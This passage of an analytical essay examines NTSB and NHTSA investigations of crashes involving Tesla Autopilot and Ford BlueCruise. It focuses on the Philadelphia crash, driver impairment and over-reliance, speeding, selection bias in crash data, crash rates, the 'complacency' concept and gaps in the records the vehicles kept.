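The other four crashes happened on limited-access highways, so the same restriction would not have prevented them. Ford already limits hands-free driving with BlueCruise to highways it has approved, and both Fords crashed on approved highways. Ford's restriction also applies only to hands-free driving, so drivers can still use BlueCruise with their hands on the wheel on most roads with suitable lane markings.

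Misuse is harder to judge from weather than from road type. Tesla's manual advised against using Autopilot in bad weather with poor visibility, but a road can be slippery on a clear day. The loss-of-traction crashes in NHTSA's file therefore can't all count as misuse.

### Philadelphia

The Philadelphia driver, who was 23, joined Interstate 95 at about 3:13 a.m. on 3 March 2024 in a Ford Mach-E registered to someone with the same surname. A witness who entered the highway at the same place told police that the car had passed her on the right at about 80 mph.

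A disabled Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane more than three miles ahead. The driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help and was getting out of his car, while the Prius driver stood nearby. The NTSB obtained data from Ford covering the last two minutes of the Mach-E's approach. The time the Mach-E passed the first 45 mph sign is calculated from its later speed.

| Time before impact | Speed | Event |
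|---|---|---|
| 1 minute 53 seconds | 77 mph | BlueCruise available but not engaged; driver looking away from the road |
| 1 minute 43 seconds | 78 mph | BlueCruise engaged, hands required |
| 1 minute 26 seconds | 78 mph | BlueCruise switched to hands-free |
| About 50 seconds | Not recorded | Car passed the first 45 mph sign |
| 26 seconds | 71 mph | Alert for looking away from the road |
| 0 seconds | 72 mph | Car hit the Elantra |

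Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. The impact pushed the Elantra into the Prius and killed both men. The Ford's driver had minor injuries. She told police that the car had been in "auto drive" and that she had been going no faster than 64 mph.

A hospital measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her blood serum about three and a half hours after the crash. Serum holds more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided this figure by 1.2 to get 0.105. It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, at between 0.01 and 0.025 g/dL an hour. This gave an estimate of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, around twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. If she was still absorbing alcohol when she crashed, the true level was lower.

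A blood sample also contained THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. The amount could mean that she had used cannabis within hours, or that she was a frequent user who had last used it much earlier. She was probably using a phone too, and appears to have held it where the car's camera would register her as watching the road.

Her speed would have made the crash hard to avoid even for a sober driver. The road curved, and the stopped Elantra was visible from at least 524 feet away if no other vehicle blocked the view. A car covers that distance in about five seconds at 71 mph and nearly eight at 45 mph. But the Hyundai Genesis that swerved round the stopped cars may have hidden them until the Ford was about 209 feet away, too close to stop from 71 mph. From 45 mph, the Ford could have braked to a stop in less than 100 feet, which would have left a driver about 1.7 seconds to react.

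### Alcohol or over-reliance?

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the driver's impairment first, then distraction "stemming from overreliance on and misuse of" BlueCruise. It listed her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to make the car's speed-limiting function work properly with BlueCruise. It did not estimate how much each factor mattered, and it wrote in its full report that they may have interacted.

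The evidence for over-reliance is weaker here than at San Antonio. The board inferred it from the alert 26 seconds before impact and from the way the driver probably held her phone. Both fit over-reliance, but drunk drivers also look away and use phones in cars without automation. The NTSB reports that 12,429 people died in 2023 in US crashes involving at least one alcohol-impaired driver. A driver at twice the legal alcohol limit could easily have hit the Elantra without any automation.

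The board also wrote that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in this crash, but elsewhere in the report it said it could not determine how familiar she was with BlueCruise or how much experience she had with the car. The evidence does not rule out that she misunderstood what BlueCruise could do.

Automation could still have made her drinking more dangerous. A drunk driver who has to steer may notice that she is drifting and slow down or stop, but she loses that warning when the car keeps itself in its lane. Automation could also have made her safer for most of the trip by keeping her from hitting the barrier. One crash can't show which effect is larger, and neither can Wiedemann and colleagues' experiment, because it tested lower alcohol levels and a car that alerted drivers when they needed to take over.

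### Did automation lead drivers to take risks?

The best evidence on speeding comes from ordinary driving. Samuel Monfort and colleagues (2022) studied 40 drivers in the Boston area who borrowed a Range Rover Evoque or a Volvo S90 for about a month. On limited-access highways, the drivers were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the speed limit with adaptive cruise control or partial automation on than when driving manually. Where the limit was 55 mph, those who were speeding went a little over 1 mph faster with the systems on.

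The study compared the same people with the systems on and off, so the result can't be due to fast drivers being more likely to buy these cars. Drivers may still have switched the systems on when they already wanted to go fast. The 1998 simulator study had a similar result, which makes it more likely that automation itself has some effect, perhaps because the car holds a speed set above the limit without the small drops that occur in manual driving. But an increase of about 1 mph accounts for very little of the 27 mph by which the Philadelphia driver exceeded the limit.

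The crash records suggest that at least two of the drivers took risks without automation. Ohio had recorded eight speeding violations by the Williston driver in about five years, the last for driving at 64 mph in a 35 mph zone. He also drove at 74 mph on US 27A, where 85 per cent of traffic in a later speed study went at 69 mph or less.

The Philadelphia driver was doing 77 mph before she switched BlueCruise on, so it can't have caused her to reach that speed. She was also looking away from the road, though possibly at the controls she needed to engage it. But BlueCruise was on when she passed the 45 mph signs, and it did not slow the car for them. A driver controlling the speed herself might have slowed down, though one this drunk might well not have.

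The Delray Beach driver had a "Safe Driver" designation on his licence, but it was based on his record before 2012 and is weak evidence of how he drove in 2019. Of the three drivers, only he had records with no clear sign of earlier risk-taking, yet he still used Autopilot at 14 mph over the limit on a road Tesla had not designed it for.

Ford's optional speed-limiting function, Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, would still have allowed speeding. It let drivers set a speed up to 20 mph over the posted limit, which meant 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB inferred from the car's higher speed that the function was off, assuming that the camera would have read the 45 mph signs. If the camera had missed the signs, the function would have allowed 75 mph, because Ford's map still listed the limit as 55 mph.

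The board asked Ford to require the function with more suitable tolerances, and asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for automation. A lower maximum would make automated driving slower whether automation encourages speeding or attracts people who speed. But the Philadelphia driver had been doing 77 mph without BlueCruise less than two minutes before the crash, and could have kept doing so. The board also repeated its call for every new car to have equipment that can detect an impaired driver and prevent or limit driving. Congress had told the department to issue a rule on such equipment by November 2024, but the department missed the deadline.

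## How far crash investigations can confirm a laboratory prediction

To confirm the laboratory prediction, investigators have to separate over-reliance from every other reason a driver might fail to brake, and they have to do so using only drives that ended in a crash. In the Philadelphia crash, they had a blood test, a photograph of the driver and a record of her speed, but still couldn't determine how much her reliance on BlueCruise had contributed. They had less evidence in most of the other crashes.

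### The drivers who braked in time

Crash files omit the drivers who braked in time, so they can look much the same whether few drivers are inattentive or many.

Suppose 2,000 drivers using partial automation each come up behind a stopped vehicle that their car won't brake for. An attentive driver has a 1 per cent chance of hitting it, and an inattentive driver has an 80 per cent chance. The table compares the outcomes when inattention is rare and when it is common.

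| | Inattention rare | Inattention common |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive drivers | 100 (5%) | 1,000 (50%) |
| Crashes among inattentive drivers | 80 | 800 |
| Crashes among attentive drivers | 19 | 10 |
| Share of crashes with an inattentive driver | 81% | 99% |

Inattention is ten times as common in the second case, but the share of crashes that involve it rises only from 81 to 99 per cent. In both cases, someone who saw only the crashes could easily conclude that most drivers don't watch the road.

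To work backwards from crashes to drivers, an investigator has to know how much inattention raises the risk. If inattentive drivers are *R* times as likely to crash, and they account for a share *s* of the crashes, then their share *p* of all the drivers is given by:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (1/*R*) × *s*/(1 − *s*)

In NHTSA's crash file, 82 per cent of drivers braked in the last second or not at all. If all of them were inattentive, and inattention made a crash 80 times as likely, then about 5 per cent of all drivers in that situation were inattentive. If inattention made a crash only 10 times as likely, about 31 per cent were. The crash file can't show which estimate is closer, because working out how much inattention raised the risk requires data on drivers who didn't crash.

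The share also can't show whether automation made anyone inattentive, because the file contains no ordinary cars for comparison.

Conclusions about why these crashes happen depend heavily on which crashes investigators select, as two NHTSA files on Tesla show. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), which closed NHTSA's first Autopilot investigation, found that the car and driver had less than three seconds to react in most of the incidents, which could suggest that sudden hazards were the main problem. In the 2024 file, the driver had at least five seconds in more than half of the frontal crashes with timing data, which could suggest that drivers weren't watching. The difference may not reflect any change in drivers, because the two figures cover different kinds of crashes. The 2017 report looked at airbag crashes that happened during Autopilot use or within 15 seconds of it, including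 some in which another vehicle hit the Tesla. The 2024 figure covers only crashes in which the Tesla hit something in front of it.

An attentive driver hardly ever hits something that has been in plain view for ten seconds, so the 19 crashes of that kind in NHTSA's file are good evidence that some drivers do on real roads what participants did in simulators. The way crashes were selected for the file can't have created this behavior, so they support a prediction that some people will fail to respond. But selection can hide how common the behavior is, so testing a prediction about how many people will fail also requires a count of those who did respond.

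### What crash rates add

A crash rate avoids part of this problem because it counts crashes per mile driven. In 2017 NHTSA used Tesla's mileage and airbag data to calculate crash rates for Model S and Model X cars. It found that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by almost 40 per cent per mile after the cars received Autosteer.

The drop in the crash rate is weaker evidence against the laboratory warnings than it appears, because the rate after installation covers all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. Only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation, so the comparison is partly between different cars and owners. Tesla also improved its emergency braking through software updates during those months, and that alone could have prevented crashes.

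The 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made a more careful comparison and found no lower crash rate for cars with Level 2 systems. According to the NTSB, it covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017, and it allowed for differences such as headlight ratings. But these systems were older than BlueCruise, and the study compared cars with and without the feature rather than miles driven with it on and off.

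That difference can hide a large effect. Suppose that a tenth of these cars' crashes would normally happen on the stretches of road where owners use the system. If the system doubled the risk there, the cars' overall crash rate would rise by only 10 per cent. If it halved the risk, the overall rate would fall by 5 per cent. Ordinary variation among owners could mask either change.

An unchanged crash rate is also compatible with the laboratory findings. Researchers predicted that drivers would respond badly when automation failed without warning, not that automation would cause more crashes overall. A system that keeps tired drivers in their lane might prevent about as many crashes as it causes.

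Calculating a crash rate for Autopilot miles alone would require complete data from Tesla, which NHTSA found Tesla doesn't have. A car can report a crash only if it has a cellular connection and an undamaged antenna, so Tesla is likely to miss some very severe crashes. It is also likely to miss most mild ones, because they don't set off an airbag. NHTSA staff found Autopilot crashes that Tesla had not learned of from its cars. Tesla's published comparisons of driving with and without Autopilot also usually count airbag-type crashes.

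Missing crashes make both rates too low, but they bias the comparison only if a larger share is missing for one kind of driving than the other. That could easily happen, because people use Autopilot more on some roads than others, and a crash at motorway speed is more likely to set off an airbag than one in a car park. So there is still no reliable figure for how often cars crash with Autopilot on, or for how often they would have crashed on the same roads without it.

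### What a missing response reveals

The NTSB explains in its 2026 report how it concluded that drivers in its earlier cases were disengaged. It had phone records for the Mountain View crash. In the Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach crashes, it inferred disengagement because the drivers did not respond to an obvious hazard that an attentive driver would have had time to react to.

That inference is reasonable, but the same vehicle log could result whether the driver was reading a message, looked at the truck without taking it in, expected the car to brake, or had fainted. If a log shows only an unbraked collision, investigators therefore can't tell from it whether the crash supports the research on distraction, on rare hazards or on trust.

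One weakness in NHTSA's account of the Williston crash is that it treats the time the truck was in view as the length of the driver's distraction. Its reconstruction showed that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, and NHTSA then wrote that the crash appeared to have involved at least seven seconds of distraction. The same report includes data from General Motors on people driving with similar automation. Most of their glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, and the report describes distractions of more than seven seconds as uncommon. This driver may have been one of the uncommon cases, since those are the drivers most likely to crash. Or he may have looked up at least once and misjudged what he saw.

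The six cases differ a great deal in what else investigators knew:

| Crash | Evidence about attention, apart from the failure to respond |
|---|---|
| Williston | Hands rarely on the wheel; phone too damaged to examine conclusively |
| Culver City | Driver said he was looking ahead; an eyewitness gave a different account |
| Mountain View | A game open on the phone, and data use that fitted online play |
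| Delray Beach | No hands detected on the wheel; no call or text at the time |
| San Antonio | Gaze recorded for the last five seconds; two earlier alerts |
| Philadelphia | Gaze recorded as on the road; photograph of an object like a phone; one earlier alert |

San Antonio is the only case where a gaze record covering the last seconds shows the driver looking away. Even there, the NTSB never obtained records for a second phone the driver had with him, which used an internet calling number.

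The Philadelphia record is harder to interpret. The car's monitor rated the driver as attentive for the last five seconds before the crash, with high confidence, but the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. If looking away counts as evidence of disengagement and looking ahead can be explained away, it is fair to ask what record would have counted against a finding of disengagement. The NTSB responded by testing the camera with a raised phone, and the test shows that the gaze record can't rule out phone use. It doesn't show that she was reading the phone, and the police could not download the phone's contents.

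Even a perfect gaze record could show that a driver was inattentive without establishing that over-reliance on the automation was the reason. To help determine this in the San Antonio crash, investigators would want to know whether the driver looked at the navigation screen less when he was driving by hand. He had switched between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise several times on that trip, which could have provided that comparison. But the Ford's monitoring module saves gaze data only when BlueCruise is on.

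The NTSB has to find a probable cause, but it doesn't have to choose between psychological theories. Its definition of over-reliance is broad enough to cover both a driver who looks away because the car seems to be driving well and one who leaves the braking to the car. A finding of over-reliance could therefore be correct in all six crashes and still provide little evidence about which experiments had predicted them.

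### Does "complacency" explain anything?

The NTSB took its terms from laboratory research and interpreted these crashes with that research in mind, so its agreement with the laboratory prediction is weaker support than an independent finding would be.

A more basic objection predates Autosteer by eleven years. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used complacency as their main example of an everyday notion that science had adopted without justification. They argued that such notions replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that researchers can measure. They added that no evidence can disprove these notions and that people readily stretch them to situations they were never meant to cover. They proposed studying how people perform and relying less on guesses about their state of mind.

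A crash report can easily become circular if an investigator says that a driver failed to brake because he was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is that he failed to brake. *The danger of losing situation awareness* makes a similar criticism of Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model, which links complacency to a loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. It notes that John Flach had warned about such circular explanations some 15 years earlier.

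The word "complacent" can also imply blame. Moray and Inagaki wrote, in a passage quoted in the consultancy Aerossurance's article on safety investigations, *Complacency*, that calling behavior complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. This makes the term awkward for the NTSB, which does not assign blame.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008, and the experiments on complacency support them by showing that the idea can be tested and can fail. The 1993 comparison of constant and variable automation did not find complacency when participants had only the gauges to watch, which counts against any claim that automation always makes people complacent.

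This defence works much better for the laboratory than for crash reports, because an experimenter has a comparison group, while an investigator usually has one driver, who may be dead. An investigator can still rule out other explanations. In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB ruled out intoxication, a mechanical defect, the weather and the road, and found no evidence of fatigue. This makes its conclusion more than a label, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that the driver would have been just as distracted in an ordinary car.

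Dekker and Hollnagel's remedy also suits this subject well. The San Antonio driver's recorded glances show his performance without any guess about his state of mind, and they can be compared with experiments on how often people look up and how long they need to notice a hazard. Calling him complacent adds a claim about why he looked up so little, which is the least-supported part of the account.

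Borrowing terms from laboratory research did not determine what investigators concluded. NHTSA discussed distraction, mode confusion and misuse at some length in its 2017 report, yet found no defect in Autopilot. By 2024 it was mainly the evidence that had changed, and it included hundreds of crashes and measurements of how long hazards had been in view. Those measurements don't depend on what anyone calls the drivers' behavior, so they are better independent support for the laboratory findings than the word "overreliance" in six statements of probable cause.

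### What the cars failed to record

The Ford module that stores most of the information about BlueCruise is designed to keep two seconds of data from before a crash. In the Philadelphia crash, those data showed another car, almost certainly the Hyundai Genesis that had swerved round the stopped vehicles, moving out of the way, but not when it had begun to move. The NTSB therefore could not determine whether the obstacle had appeared suddenly or had been visible to the driver for as long as five seconds. At 71 mph, even an alert driver would have had no room to stop for an obstacle that appeared suddenly, whereas hitting one that had been visible for five seconds would fit a failure to watch the road.

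At San Antonio, the same module, the only one that records forward collision warnings, recorded nothing about the crash. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived, so it still had some. Without data from the module, nobody knows whether the Ford's sensors had detected the Honda. The board writes that the forward collision warning began to engage only in the Philadelphia crash, but the surviving data can't rule out a warning at San Antonio. A timely one is unlikely, because the system detects stationary cars poorly at that speed.

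Police could not have filled these gaps. Investigators needed Ford's help to read the data, and without it they could not even have established that BlueCruise was on. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

The federal crash reports include only crashes that manufacturers know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 per cent of the total. The next-highest figure was 99, and Ford reported 35. The NTSB attributes much of the gap to automatic reporting, since 83 per cent of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmitted.

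Automatic reporting can't be the whole explanation, though. If Tesla had reported only the other 17 per cent of its crashes, that would still have been about 415, four times as many as any other carmaker. Tesla may have had more cars on the road with these systems, its owners may have used them more, or the cars may have crashed more often per mile. The reports don't include the mileage needed to tell these explanations apart. Because so many of the reports come from Tesla, most of what anyone knows about partial-automation crashes concerns one company's design. That limits how far the reports can confirm a prediction about people and automation in general.

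These gaps affect the evidence differently. A module probably fails to save its data regardless of where the driver was looking, so the failure reduces the evidence without skewing it. Reporting only airbag crashes does skew the evidence, because it includes the high-speed frontal collisions but misses many less severe crashes, including some that followed an unnoticed loss of automatic steering.

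Better crash records are possible. European rules require new cars to store the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash, according to the NTSB. A US rule that NHTSA issued in December 2024 lengthens the basic crash record from five seconds to 20 but doesn't require any data on automation. NHTSA had planned a further proposal covering automation data but dropped the plan in 2025.

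### The cars in front

In both Ford crashes, the driver of a car ahead had just avoided the same stopped vehicle. Those drivers are the nearest thing in the files to an experimental comparison group, because they faced the same obstacle on the same road, in the same lighting and weather.

In the San Antonio crash, the driver of the Chevrolet, which had no cruise control, told the NTSB that she changed lanes faster than usual but did not jerk the wheel. She didn't recall seeing any lights on the Honda. In the Philadelphia crash, the Genesis driver swerved, lost control and hit the barriers. The driver of a Toyota Corolla in the next lane also noticed a stopped car with its hazard lights on, just before the Ford hit it.

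The Chevrolet driver's account is good evidence that a driver going close to the Ford's speed could see the Honda in time if they were watching the road. It weakens the excuse that nobody could have avoided a dark car on a motorway at night. The Genesis driver's case is less useful evidence because she crashed while avoiding the stopped cars, and investigators don't know how fast she was going when she saw them. Her crash suggests that the stopped cars were hard to avoid safely even for a driver who responded to them.

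Neither comparison can show that automation made the difference, because each involves only two drivers, who differed in more than their cars. The Ford driver in San Antonio was looking for a charging station, and the one in Philadelphia was drunk. The Chevrolet driver was also about to leave the motorway, which may have made her more alert than usual.

Selection affects these comparisons too. Any cars that reach a stopped vehicle before the first collision must have missed it. Had the Chevrolet hit the Honda, the crash would have involved no partial automation, and the NTSB would probably never have investigated it. The driver in front was therefore bound to have got past, and this would have been equally true if the Ford's driver had been steering for himself.

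It would be more useful to know how many drivers got past the Honda. Eastbound Interstate 10 carries about 52,000 vehicles a day at that point, an average of 36 a minute. If traffic that night was a quarter of the average and the Honda had been there for five minutes, about 45 vehicles would have passed it, perhaps 15 of them in its lane. Some of those drivers may have been using partial automation and steered round the Honda without difficulty. Investigators interviewed one driver who had got past and was still close enough to see the crash in her mirror.
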